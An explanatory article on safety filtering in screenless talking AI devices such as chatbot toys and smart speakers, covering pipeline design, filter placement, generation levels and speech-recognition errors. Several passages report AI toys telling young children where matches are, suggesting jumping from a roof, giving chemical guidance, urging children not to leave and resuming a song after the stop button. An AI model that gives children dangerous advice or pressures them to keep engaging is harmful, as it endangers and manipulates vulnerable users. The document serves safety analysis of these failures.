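# Safety filtering of spoken AI in devices without screens

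## How a talking device works and where a filter can sit

Screenless talking devices converse through a microphone and a loudspeaker and have no display on which the listener could read, check or report anything. Smart speakers are the familiar example, and toy companies now also sell plush animals that talk using a chatbot. A large language model, the kind of program that runs ChatGPT, writes each reply during the conversation, so nobody at the company reads it before a child hears it. A filter, also called a guardrail, is any check outside the model that can block, change or stop what the device plays.

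Older talking toys had little need for a safety filter because writers scripted their answers in advance. When a child held down the belt buckle of Hello Barbie, a Mattel doll from 2015, the doll recorded her and sent the recording over Wi-Fi to a server, where software picked the most relevant of thousands of scripted lines. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the yearly toy-safety report of the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, contrasts that doll with newer toys, which can generate a new answer to any question. The newer toys run on models much like those in chatbots for adults, and *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) lists inaccuracy, inappropriate content and unpredictable behaviour among the problems they inherit. Campaigners found more than 50 of these toys on Amazon's US site, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding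 Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), and in two of the seven toys that PIRG tested for its 2026 report, the filters grew less reliable as the conversation went on.

### One exchange, step by step

One example of a talking device is a plush toy for a five-year-old, which contains a microphone, a loudspeaker, a small processor and a Wi-Fi radio. The processor is too weak to run a large language model, so the toy sends the child's speech to a model on a server and plays the audio that comes back. A child laying out cards for a game of pairs might ask the toy, "Where are the matches?"

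Talking devices differ in what starts a recording. FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, one of the toys that Murray and colleagues bought, records only while the child presses a button in its paw. Miko 3, a robot on wheels with a screen, starts recording when it hears "Hey Miko" or "Hello Miko" and continues for ten seconds after the user stops talking. Curio's rocket Grok records everything near it for as long as it is on, and it interrupted the researchers' conversations several times. These differences affect what a filter has to judge, because nearly all the speech recorded with a button is meant for the toy, while an open microphone can also pick up a television or a quarrel in the next room and pass it on as a question.

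Then the system must decide whether the child has finished speaking. If the child holds down a button to talk, releasing it marks the end. Without a button, software has to guess, a task engineers call voice activity detection. The simpler method waits for silence. In the example settings in OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, a turn ends after 500 milliseconds without speech. Semantic detection instead uses a classifier to estimate from the words how likely it is that the speaker is done, so it waits longer after a sentence that trails off in "ummm" than after a firm statement.

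Small children often pause to think in the middle of a sentence, and *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) cites earlier work that documented turn-taking trouble between young children and generative toys. If a device wrongly guesses that a child has finished, it can change the meaning of the question. For example, a child might say "Where are the matches", pause for a second, and add "with the ducks on?" A device that treats half a second of silence as the end of a turn would send only the first part, so a question about cards would be taken as a question about fire.

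In a chained pipeline, three programs then run in sequence. A speech recogniser turns the recording into text. A language model reads the text, along with standing instructions about the toy's character and the child's age, and writes a reply. A synthesiser turns the reply into a voice. OpenAI's *Voice agents* recommends this design where each stage needs to be visible or replaceable. The developer can store the transcript, run policy checks, and start the synthesiser only once an answer has been approved. The audio travels back over Wi-Fi, the toy's processor collects it in a short queue called a buffer, and the loudspeaker plays it.

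Errors in one stage carry into the next. Miko 3's recogniser sometimes transcribed the robot's name as "CS GO", a shooting game for players of 17 and over. One researcher said "Hey Miko, dance" and got an answer about a dance move in that game. The same mistake occurred with the user's age set to five. The researchers could see the cause because Miko 3 shows the recognised words on its screen. With the plush toy, they would have heard only the odd answer.

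Murray and colleagues also got different replies to the same question, as one would expect from models that pick their words partly at random. A toy that handles the question about matches well once may therefore handle it badly the next time.

### Speech-to-speech and full duplex

A speech-to-speech model replaces the three programs with one that takes in audio and produces audio, with no separate text stage that must finish first. This shortens the wait and, as OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* explains, gives the model the tone and inflection of the user's voice, which a transcript leaves out.

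In such a system, a separate recogniser can still transcribe the child's words, but it runs alongside the model, so its transcript may arrive after the reply has begun. OpenAI tells developers to treat the transcript as a "rough guide" because it may differ from the model's own interpretation of the sound. A filter that reads the transcript can therefore miss a problem. For example, the recogniser may write "patches" where the model has responded to "matches", and the filter will let the question through. The server sends the words of the reply in pieces alongside the pieces of audio, whereas a chained pipeline has the words before it has any audio.

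A developer can regain some control over the input. OpenAI lets developers turn off the automatic reply while keeping end-of-speech detection on. The model then replies only when the developer's program signals it to, and the program can run moderation during the pause, though this delays the answer.

Both designs still take turns. A full-duplex model, such as the voice model now in ChatGPT, instead listens and speaks at the same time and decides many times a second whether to talk, keep listening, pause or interrupt (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026). It needs no separate end-of-speech detector, but it also doesn't divide the conversation into the separate messages that moderation software normally reads. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still need separate user and assistant messages,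 so a server has to create them from continuous speech using partial transcripts and timing. The newest message is provisional, because its wording and the speaker it is attributed to can change as more speech arrives. A filter can act on the provisional text and risk responding to words that nobody said, or wait for the final version while the toy goes on talking.

### Where a filter can act

The table follows the order of the exchange. Its second row covers training and instructions, which are not strictly filters because they work inside the model, but they determine how much the filters have to catch.

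| Position | What there is to examine | What a builder can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words | The recording or its transcript | Refuse or redirect before a reply exists |
| The model's instructions and training | Nothing during the conversation; the work comes beforehand | Make unsafe replies rarer |
| The reply as text | The words, whole or in pieces | Block or rewrite them before synthesis |
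| The reply as audio | The sound itself, or a transcript of it | Keep the audio from the loudspeaker |
| The loudspeaker | The buffer, plus verdicts from other checks | Cut the sound, play a prepared sentence |
| The logs | The whole conversation | Alert a caregiver, change settings for next time |

A filter can check the user's words early, but this is not enough on its own, because a harmless remark can draw a harmful answer. Safety training is not enough on its own either. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged, in a statement that Murray and colleagues quote, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions as parts of the model's safety training degrade. In a chained pipeline, the most convenient place to check is the text of the reply, which is complete before the device speaks it. In a speech-to-speech design, the builder has to check the audio or the text that arrives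 with it.

OpenAI offers several types of connection, and the choice determines what controls the loudspeaker. With WebRTC, the server manages the buffer of outgoing audio and tracks how much of it has played. With a WebSocket, the client (here the toy, if it connects directly) manages playback and must stop the sound itself when the user interrupts. A toy maker who picks the WebSocket therefore controls the last point at which speech can be stopped, but has to write the code that stops it.

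Several companies may share these positions. Curio's privacy policy names four outside firms that may handle a child's data, including OpenAI, and the toy maker may own little more than the instructions and the loudspeaker. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that it gives companies some tools to detect harmful content, but they could not establish whether toy makers are required to use these tools or whether they use them at all. OpenAI has safeguards at most of these positions in its own product. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists safety training, checks on inputs and outputs during the conversation, a spoken safety message, ending the call in higher-risk cases, and later monitoring and review. It also lists support resources in text, which a plush toy cannot display.

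### What the filter has to catch

For a young listener, sexual content is the obvious category to filter. Directions to dangerous objects are another, and the matches question has come up with a real device. Miko 3, with the user's age set to five, said matches could be found "in the kitchen drawer or near the fireplace". A check for self-harm needs to keep monitoring the conversation after the first alarming sentence. *AI Toys* (2026), a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents on media, describes a tester who made several self-harm statements to the toy Bondu on an account for an eight-year-old. Bondu responded appropriately and flagged the exchange for parents. In the next exchange, it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals and flagged nothing.

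Pressure to keep talking is harder to recognise, and a word list will miss it because none of the individual words is objectionable. When a researcher told Curio's Grok "I'm going to leave", the toy answered "Oh, no. Bummer" and proposed doing something fun together instead. When asked how it would feel if the user left, Miko 3 gave a reply about being very sad.

False advice can sound just as friendly. A tester on another eight-year-old's account told Miko 3 about jumping from a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. Miko 3's suggestions included "your roof, or a window", with a reminder to be safe. For an older person who asks a smart speaker how many tablets to take, false advice may well matter more than all the other categories.

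The jumping exchange became dangerous only at its third question. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) builds that pattern into KIDBench, a set of test questions like those children aged 7 to 11 might ask a model. It covers ten safety categories and adds follow-up questions, because a model can give out harmful information in pieces. A filter that checks one sentence at a time will miss this because no single piece is alarming.

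A filter can let unsafe content through (a miss) or block harmless content (a false alarm). The miss rate is the share of unsafe replies that it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless replies that it blocks. When harmless replies far outnumber unsafe ones, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. As an invented example, suppose the plush toy composes 200 replies a day, one of them unsafe, and its filter has a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The filter will block about four harmless replies a day (2% of 199) and let through one unsafe reply every 20 days on average. A stricter setting would let unsafe replies through less often but block more harmless ones.

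False alarms also cause problems. If the toy answers a question about picture cards with "ask a grown-up", the child learns that the phrase means nothing in particular. The wrong stock phrase can also make the toy harder to control. When a Common Sense Media tester pressed Miko 3's stop button during an unwanted song, the robot played "I think you can check with a grown-up on that" and resumed the song. It did the same when the tester pressed the button a second time.

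### Why speech is harder to moderate than a text chat

For the plush toy, even an accurate verdict is a miss if it arrives one second after playback, because the toy cannot revise what the child has heard. Text on a screen can be corrected in place. A company that moderates a text chat can partly make up for a late verdict by deleting the message or replacing it with a warning, though the user may have already read it. An app can also revise a provisional transcript on its screen as more speech comes in. Once the toy's loudspeaker has played "in the kitchen drawer", a filter can only stop the next words and play a correction, which a five-year-old may not connect to the earlier words.

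The listener also has no text to reread, check or report. A five-year-old could not use a report button anyway, but a parent could glance at a display from across the room. With the plush toy, the parent depends on what the child repeats and what the company's app has kept. In a poll by Common Sense Media, 33% of parents whose children use AI toys were unsure whether the toy had ever said something inappropriate, and only 4% said it had. The group's testers rated 27% of the outputs in their assessment unsuitable for children. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the testers were looking for problems and the poll counted parents rather than outputs. Still, a company that relies on complaints will learn about few of its filter's misses.

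The app is an imperfect substitute for a screen. Common Sense Media found that "real-time" notifications of risky content came significantly late and that words were missing, without explanation, from the transcripts shown to parents. When a child interrupts a speech-to-speech reply, OpenAI's interface can cut the audio at the right moment but cannot supply a transcript that ends at the same point, because the model cannot align words and sound precisely enough. A parent may therefore not be able to tell from the log whether the child heard a particular word, such as "drawer" in a reply about matches.

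## Choosing how freely the device may speak

Before designing a filter, a builder has to decide how much freedom the device will have in what it says, because this settles how much the filter has to catch. There are roughly four levels:

- The device plays recorded or scripted lines. Writers compose everything in advance, and software only picks the line.
- The device looks up an answer in sources that the company has approved, such as a children's encyclopedia, and reads it aloud.
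- A model writes new replies, but only within set topics or activities, such as a story game. Anything else gets a fixed answer.
- A model writes a new reply to whatever the user brings up. This is open generation.

The plush toy would answer "Where are the matches?" differently at each level. A scripted toy that plays a pairs card game might say "Turn over two cards and see!" whatever the child meant. A toy that reads from approved sources might play a passage about fire safety. A model confined to the card game could suggest looking near the duck cards. An open model could suggest that too, or it could tell the child to look for matchsticks in the kitchen drawer.

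### Intents, skills and child profiles

Before Amazon and Google rebuilt their voice assistants around large language models, Alexa and Google Assistant worked mainly by sorting requests into a fixed set of categories, called intents, that developers had defined. Setting a timer was one intent and asking about the weather was another. A classifier chose the intent and extracted the details, so "Set a timer for ten minutes" became the timer intent with a duration of ten minutes. A routine for that intent then started the timer and filled in a prepared sentence. If a request matched no intent, the assistant apologised or searched for an answer.

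This limits what a device can say. If a toy has an intent for the card game and none for finding things around the house, it cannot tell a child where the matches are, however the child asks. The toy can still pick the wrong intent and recite the rules of the card game to a child who has just said her arm hurts.

Outside companies could add their own intents and replies through add-ons, which Amazon calls skills and Google calls actions. Amazon checks each skill against its policies before publishing it, a step called certification. But the replies often come from the developer's own server, so the developer can change them after the check. Both companies narrowed the choice further for children. Google blocks signed-in children under 13 from using outside actions that lack a "For families" badge. Google may send the developer a transcript of the child's words but never the recording. Amazon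 also withholds recordings from skill developers, and the skills in Kids+, its subscription service for children, collect no personal information.

Child profiles added further restrictions. On the original Alexa, when a parent assigned an Echo speaker to a child, Amazon filtered out songs with explicit lyrics, blocked videos the parent had not approved and offered content chosen for the child's age. Google Assistant has a stricter option, "Family-friendly answers only", which limits it to basic requests such as weather and maths and to answers such as definitions from a children's dictionary. With a list of permitted answers like this one, the software does not have to recognise every kind of harmful answer.

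### What scripting achieved and what it cost

Hello Barbie shows the appeal of a script. The doll's thousands of lines were all written before any child used it, so Mattel could read every one and delete any it disliked, and children could not get the doll to say anything new.

Scripting the doll took a lot of writing, and many conversations still didn't progress. Writers had to guess what children would bring up, and the doll needed vague lines for everything else. A scripted doll can also choose the wrong line. "Yes, let's do it!" seems harmless on its own, but it is a terrible answer to "Shall I climb out of the window?" The script didn't protect the child's privacy either, because the doll sent recordings to a server. Murray and colleagues note that ten years later, OpenAI announced a partnership with Mattel.

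### An answer taken from the web

A device can give dangerous advice that it did not generate. In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa for a challenge, and it told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touch a penny to the exposed prongs, which can cause an electric shock or a fire. According to The Daily Beast, she and her mother, Kristin Livdahl, had been doing exercises from a physical education teacher on YouTube, such as rolling over with a shoe balanced on one foot, and she wanted another. Her request was innocent, so a filter on the user's words would have had no reason to block it.

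Alexa introduced the reply with "Here's something I found on the web" and named the site, as quoted in East Idaho News' *Amazon's Alexa tells 10-year-old child to touch penny to exposed plug socket*. Naming the source does little to help a child, who can't see the rest of the page or judge the site. Even an article warning against a stunt has to describe it, and the description, read aloud by itself, becomes an instruction. Approving a website is therefore a much weaker safeguard than approving the passage the device will read.

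Amazon told the BBC that it had acted as soon as it learned of the error and had updated Alexa to prevent such recommendations, according to Boing Boing's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to electrocute herself* (2021). This kind of fix depends on someone complaining, as Livdahl happened to do on Twitter.

### Using a model to write and people to review

Two years later Amazon tried a more careful way to answer children's questions. Children were asking Alexa more than 25 million questions a month, and some of the answers were hard to follow. When asked about orcas, Alexa might explain that they belong to the oceanic dolphin family and are the only living species in their genus. In its announcement of Explore with Alexa, Amazon contrasted this with a new answer in which Alexa said orcas travel through the ocean "kind of like a submarine" and asked whether the child wanted to hear more.

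To create the new answers, Amazon's team gave a language model material from sources such as the World Wildlife Fund and had it produce tens of thousands of candidate facts and trivia questions. The first topics were animals and nature. Writers who specialise in children's content helped review the candidates before the team added answers to Alexa. An Amazon product manager quoted by Good e-Reader said the review used both humans and AI, so a person may not have read every line closely. In safety terms, this is a device reading from approved sources, because the model wrote the answers before any conversation began.

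A rough estimate shows why a company can have people review tens of thousands of answers but not an open conversation. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 seconds per answer. Reviewing 20,000 answers would take about 167 hours, or one person's working month. Reviewing a separate answer to each of 25 million questions a month would take about 208,000 hours, or the work of about 1,300 people. Many children ask the same things, so a bank of reviewed answers can cover a larger share of the questions than these figures suggest. But in an open conversation, the reviewer would also have to finish before the child lost patience.

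Another advantage of reviewed answers is that corrections last. If a reviewer overlooks a mistake, every child who asks that question hears it, but once the company fixes the text, the mistake is gone. A model that writes a new reply each time can repeat the mistake in different words.

### What Alexa+ offers children

Amazon (2025) introduced its generative assistant, Alexa+, as able to talk about "virtually anything". Amazon's *About the New Explore with Alexa* says that children can now explore "virtually any topic" in conversation with the children's version. In 2023, Explore with Alexa was a reviewed collection on animals, but it is now close to open generation. No team could review answers on every topic in advance, so the model must be writing many of them live.

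Amazon has kept more limited activities alongside it. According to Amazon's *About Stories with Alexa*, when a child asks for a story, Alexa typically offers a choice between an audiobook from the Kids+ catalogue and a new story built from the child's own ideas. The audiobook is fixed content, while the new story is generated within a single activity. Kids+ still includes skills from outside companies, and Amazon lists Disney, LEGO and Sesame Street among the brands it carries. A child's Echo can therefore move between all four levels in one afternoon, and the child cannot tell which one is in use.

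In *Amazon Upgrades Alexa with AI, and a New Echo for Kids*, the journalist Magid (2025) tested how Alexa+ treats sensitive questions by asking a children's Echo and a regular one the same things. When asked about birth control, the children's version said the subject was "best discussed with a trusted grown-up like a parent or doctor" and offered to talk about another part of growing up. The adult version explained birth control in detail. When asked about Adolf Hitler, the children's version described a leader of Germany at "a very difficult time when many people were hurt" in a big war.

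Both answers would pass a filter for explicit or violent content. But the one about Hitler is so gentle that it is misleading, since the words Magid quotes present the war as something that merely happened during his time in office. A builder who checks only for unsafe content will miss this sort of error. The trial is also weak evidence that the filtering works, because it covers only a handful of questions, Amazon supplied the device, and ConnectSafely, which published the review online, receives money from Amazon Kids.

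### What Gemini for Home offers children

Google began replacing Google Assistant on its speakers with Gemini for Home in October 2025, starting with early access in the United States. Children with supervised accounts gained access in the release of 31 March 2026, according to Jetstream Blog's *What's New in Google Home* (2026). Google's head of product for the assistant, quoted by Thurrott, called it "a safe, helpful way for them to learn and play" and gave spelling for homework and quick jokes as examples.

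Google's help page *Filter Gemini for Home voice assistant responses* warns that the filters "aren't perfect" and tells parents to supervise their child and double-check the answers. On a device without a screen, supervising means staying within earshot.

Google decides whom to filter partly by voice. Its Voice Match feature identifies members of the household, and those under 18 always get filtered replies. For everyone else, the household picks one of three settings:

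| Setting | Adult with Voice Match | Guest or unrecognised speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Allow all responses | Unfiltered | Unfiltered |
| Filter responses for guests (the default) | Unfiltered | Filtered |
| Filter responses for everyone | Filtered | Filtered |

The settings matter most when recognition fails. If the system doesn't recognise a child's voice, the default setting still protects the child by treating them as a guest, but "Allow all responses" does not. If it mistakes the child for an adult in the family, only the strictest setting protects them. BGR's *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026* reports that Alexa+ can also switch to its children's mode when it recognises a child, or a parent can set the whole device to Kids Mode. A toy should treat every speaker as a child rather than try to guess.

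Parents have less say over the move to generative answers. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, a household that switches to Gemini for Home cannot go back, and its compatible speakers switch too. Children in the home also get Gemini. Google describes filtered replies as "helpful but cautious" and typically sensitive to explicit content and graphic violence. That is a looser promise than Google Assistant's restriction to weather, maths and dictionary definitions.

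Some requests probably still follow something like the old path. In April 2026 Google said it had streamlined how it recognizes commands for household devices, according to Jetstream Blog (2026), and Android Central's *Google's Gemini for Home is finally useful enough* reports that the assistant now gives short confirmations such as "Alarm set for 9 AM". This confirmation looks like a template with the time filled in, but a model could also produce the same words.

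### Comparing the four levels

| Level | Variety | Predictability | Possible misses | Effort of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted lines | Low; users soon hear repeats | High; the company can list every sentence | An approved line at the wrong moment | Heavy at the start, light afterwards |
| Approved sources | As wide as the collection | High if reviewers approve passages, lower if they approve only websites | A passage out of context, out of date or too hard for the listener | Grows with the collection |
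| Confined generation | High within the activity | Moderate; the subject is known but the words are not | Unsafe material inside the activity, or a conversation that drifts out of it | Tests on samples, plus a filter on every reply |
| Open generation | Almost unlimited | Low | Any kind of unsafe content, as well as invented facts | Continuous testing and filtering; nobody can read replies first |

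Confined generation offers limited protection because unsafe content can come up within an approved topic. A bedtime story can include a boy who finds a box of matches, and a child who supplies the plot can steer it there. Builders can tighten the limits by offering a menu of choices. Amazon's earlier story feature, Create with Alexa, had set themes and characters, along with what Amazon called carefully curated training data and content filtering. One of its first testers, the six-year-old son of an Amazon product head, soon demanded dinosaurs, which weren't on the menu.

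### The case for open generation

Children often ask questions that no writer has prepared an answer for, such as "Why does my toast look like Grandpa?" If a device replies "I don't know that one" several times a day, a child will soon stop using it. Adults who use a smart speaker for company, or who can't easily look things up on a phone, face the same problem.

Language practice is an even better argument. Learners benefit from a partner who repeats what they have just said in a slightly better form. If a child says "My duck goed swimming", a model can answer "Your duck went swimming? Where did it go?" A script can't, because its writers couldn't anticipate everything a child might say. Only studies with children can show how much practice with a toy improves their speech.

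But many of the uses companies advertise need much less freedom. Google's two examples for Gemini for Home are hardly new, since Amazon says Alexa was already helping children with spelling, maths and jokes through Kids+. For its Gemini chatbot app, Google suggests that children ask why the sky is blue, make up a silly song or get clues for a tricky maths problem. A bank of reviewed answers could cover the question about the sky, and a model limited to songs could write the song. The maths problem is the hardest to handle without live generation, because the child supplies it, but the builder could still limit the model to homework.

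### The case against it

With open generation, the device can introduce a harmful subject itself. One of the toys Murray and colleagues tested discussed sexual topics at length and added ideas the researchers had not raised. Overall, they found that the toys' guardrails varied in effectiveness and sometimes broke down entirely.

Larger companies have not solved the problem either. Common Sense Media's *Gemini Under 13* found that the extra filters in Google's chatbot for children helped avoid some kinds of harmful content, but that the chatbot still shared material younger children weren't ready for. The organisation recommends moderate use, always with direct supervision, which is easier when a child is at a tablet than in a bedroom with a talking toy. The assessment covers the app rather than the speaker, so it is indirect evidence about Gemini for Home.

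Improvisation also creates problems that a script mostly avoids. Google has added filters for minors to stop Gemini from claiming to be a person, professing human emotions or playing a harmful character. It also warns that Gemini can present false information as fact. A scripted doll's writers can leave such lines out, but the builder of an open device has to catch them however they are worded.

For a five-year-old's toy, the case against open conversation seems stronger. Reviewed answers and a few generated activities would give a child most of the fun, and a caregiver could find out beforehand what the toy talks about. An adult's smart speaker would be close to useless if it turned away most questions, so it makes more sense to allow open conversation there and restrict particular subjects.

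### Mixing levels in one device

A builder can choose different levels for different subjects. An open device can still use prepared replies where a bad answer would do the most damage, such as on self-harm or doses of medicine. A specialist can write these replies with care, and the device will give them the same way every time. Intent routing, an older method of classifying requests, becomes useful again here because it can pick out the sensitive questions and keep them away from the model. When the classification is uncertain, the router should choose the more restricted path, though this will sometimes produce a stiff answer to a harmless question.

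A router that reads the transcript can still choose the wrong response if the speech recogniser mistakes a word. If an older woman asks how many pills to take and the recogniser writes "bills", she may hear about her electricity account instead of the prepared advice to ring the pharmacist.

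## Checking what the user said when speech recognition makes mistakes

A safety filter normally checks the speech recogniser's transcript of what the user said. It searches the text for blocked phrases or runs a classifier that sorts it into categories such as self-harm and violence. If the text passes, the language model is allowed to reply; otherwise, the device plays a prepared sentence.

The filter checks only the recogniser's transcript, so it can misjudge a request that was transcribed wrongly. If a child asks where the matches are and the recogniser writes "patches", the mistake may do little harm in a chained pipeline, because the language model receives the same wrong text and will probably answer about patches. A speech-to-speech model works from the recording, so it may still tell the child where the matches are.

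Some transcription mistakes matter in both designs. If a child says "I want to hurt myself" and the transcript reads "I want to hug myself", the filter raises no alert, and a parent who reads the log finds nothing wrong.

### Word error rate

Engineers measure a recogniser by its word error rate. They compare the transcript with what the person said and count the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I). Then they divide by the number of words spoken (N):

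word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a child says "Where are the matches for the candle?" and the recogniser outputs "Where are patches for the big candle". It dropped the first "the", replaced "matches" with "patches" and added "big". That is three errors in seven words, or 43%.

Only one of these errors, "patches" for "matches", matters to a filter. If it were the only mistake, the word error rate would be 14%, but the filter would miss the question. With only the other two mistakes, the rate would be 29%, and the filter could still catch it. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) gives a similar example: writing "medication" counts as one error whether the speaker said "medicine" or "celebration".

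The word error rate can exceed 100%, because a recogniser can add any number of words. In a 2026 contest for recognising children's speech, one system turned "firetruck" into "why do not you wear", which is five errors for one spoken word, or 500%, according to Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz in *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*.

Benchmark scores can also hide differences that affect a filter, because most benchmarks convert numbers to a common form before scoring. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) left numbers as written and found that the Qwen recogniser spelled out 68% of those that the scripts gave in digits. A rule that looks for "10 tablets" would miss "ten tablets", so the builder should convert numbers to one form before the check.

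### Children

Speech recognisers make the most mistakes with the youngest speakers. In *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition*, Li (2026) tested Nvidia's Parakeet recogniser on recordings of 250 children, before and after adding a small component trained on child speech. In *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR*, Ying, Shankar and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's Whisper as released and an open model, OWSM, that they had trained further on children's recordings.

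| Age | Not adapted to children | Adapted to children | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 58.2% | 37.4% | Li |
| 5–7 | 34.2% | 14.9% | Li |
| 4–7 | 39.1% | 9.0% | Ying and colleagues |
| 8–10 | 13.5% | 7.3% | Ying and colleagues |
| 11–15 | 15.2% | 1.8% | Ying and colleagues |

The exact figures deserve some caution. Li's test had only 13 children aged three and four, and the age groups did different tasks, from saying single words to reading long passages. Ying and colleagues used three collections of recordings, including MyST, in which schoolchildren talk to a virtual science tutor. They removed the MyST recordings where an older version of Whisper had got more than half the words wrong, so the remaining ones are easier to transcribe than what a toy would pick up.

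The selection may partly explain why Whisper did much worse in another test on MyST. *KIRA* (2026), a paper on a reading-screening system, reports a word error rate of 38.1% for Whisper large-v3 on 3,027 recordings. A larger Parakeet model scored 13.9% as released and 8.8% after training on child speech. A builder who picks a recogniser for its reputation with adults could therefore get several times as many errors as necessary.

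Speech recorded in homes is even harder to transcribe. For recordings from head-mounted cameras in American homes, *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) cites word error rates of 30–37% for adults and 21–111% for children, with the youngest at the high end. Audio from a plush toy on a bedroom floor is closer to these recordings than to those of a child reading aloud in a quiet room.

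### Accents, speech impairment and dementia

An average score can hide poor results for particular accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream American and Vietnamese English.

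The gap shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. Errors for a minority accent sometimes rose from one generation of systems to the next, by as much as 65 points. A newer recogniser can therefore make the filter worse for some families even if the average improves, so a company that switches to one should repeat its tests with a range of accents.

Commercial services also make more errors with some groups of American speakers than with others. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested recognisers from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on speakers from the Pacific Northwest. The mean word error rate was 15% for Caucasian American speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers and 23% for ChicanX speakers. Amazon's recogniser had the lowest error rates, at 7–13% depending on the group.

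Illness can have a much larger effect. Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial speech recognition services on people with dysarthria, who have difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech. Word error rates were about 1–8% for mild cases, 18–32% for moderate ones and 52–69% for severe ones. The test covered only eight speakers. They wore head-mounted microphones, so a smart speaker across the room would probably do worse.

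Training on impaired speech seems to help. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025) used a much larger collection of recordings than the eight-speaker test. The best of its 22 teams reached a word error rate of 8.1%, and 12 teams beat an older version of Whisper. The two tests used different recordings, so their figures are not directly comparable.

Among older users, dementia seems to affect speech recognition more than mild cognitive impairment does. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) studied 83 older adults reading commands to Alexa. After adjusting for age and other factors, Whisper's word error rate was about 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for those without cognitive impairment, but no different for people with mild impairment. Loudness, voice quality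 and pauses predicted how many errors Whisper made. The study excluded people with severe impairment, some of whom couldn't finish reading the commands, and all participants read from a script, so it provides little evidence of how well Whisper would transcribe a confused or urgent request.

### Distant microphones and noisy rooms

People rarely speak directly into a smart speaker. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, recorded 15 adults in an echo-free chamber and used simulated acoustics to place their voices in 14 furnished rooms with background noise. Across the 15 leading recognisers, the mean word error rate was:

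- 4.4% close to the microphone, without noise
- 10.1% at a distance, with little noise
- 20.5% at a distance, with moderate noise
- 41.3% at a distance, with heavy noise

Error rates rose by another one to three percentage points when the speaker moved around. The recognisers had almost equal error rates on clean speech, between 3.8% and 5.4%, but ranged from 28% to 57% in heavy noise, so results on clean speech are a poor basis for choosing a recogniser for a kitchen. The test used a single microphone, and a device that combines several to focus on one speaker may do better.

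Other people's voices are especially disruptive. When several people talked in the background, the streaming systems in *Beyond Word Error Rate* had error rates between 38.7% and 94.9%, mostly because they left out words. Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 clips. An empty transcript gives a filter nothing to block, so the program has to treat it as a failed check rather than a safe request.

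### Text that nobody spoke

A recogniser can also produce words when nobody has spoken. Whisper, the best-studied case, generates text much as a language model does, so it can output a fluent sentence even when the recording contains little or no speech.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, tested Whisper large-v3 on recordings of everyday sounds. Although Whisper has its own test for the absence of speech, it produced text for 44% of the clips in one collection and 76% in another. The invented text typically consists of acknowledgements, conversational fillers and phrases like those at the end of subtitles, and most of it would pass a safety filter. But they also cite Koenecke and colleagues, who found unsupported content in about 1% of Whisper transcripts and potentially harmful or misleading statements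 in roughly 38% of those cases. A parent could therefore get an alert about something the child never said.

Noise around real speech can have the same effect. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that adding other sounds before or after speech often led Whisper to invent text, and then tested this on clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly. Small models can be particularly bad. In heavy noise, the two smallest Whisper models that Saini and colleagues tested had error rates of 117% and 137%, as they repeated phrases or made up whole sentences. These are also the models most likely to fit on a toy's processor.

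One remedy is to run a separate speech detector and pass on only the parts that contain a voice. Another is to alter Whisper's internal calculations. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala did this and cut the share of clips with invented text from 44% to 8% in one collection and from 76% to 3% in the other. On audiobook recordings, this version rejected 1.9% of real speech, while a stricter version that nearly eliminated the invented text rejected 9.7%. Aparin, Popov and colleagues used a related method to reduce the rate from 87% to 27% on their own test sounds (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026).

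A talk button is simpler and keeps most silence and household noise out of the recording, though a child can still hold it down without speaking.

### How recognition errors weaken a filter

A simple formula shows how much protection the errors take away. Let *a* be the share of unsafe requests that the recogniser transcribes well enough for the filter to work normally. Let *r1* be the filter's detection rate on those good transcripts and *r2* its detection rate on the bad ones. Then:

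overall detection = a × r1 + (1 − a) × r2

In an invented example with *a* = 0.8, r1 = 0.9 and r2 = 0.3, overall detection is 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78. A filter that catches 90 of 100 typed unsafe requests would catch only 78 when people speak them, so its misses would rise from 10 to 22. If noise lowers *a* to 0.5, the filter would catch 60.

The formula can also help a builder decide what to improve. In the example, raising *r1* to 0.95 with a better classifier brings overall detection to 0.82, while raising *a* to 0.9 with a better recogniser brings it to 0.84.

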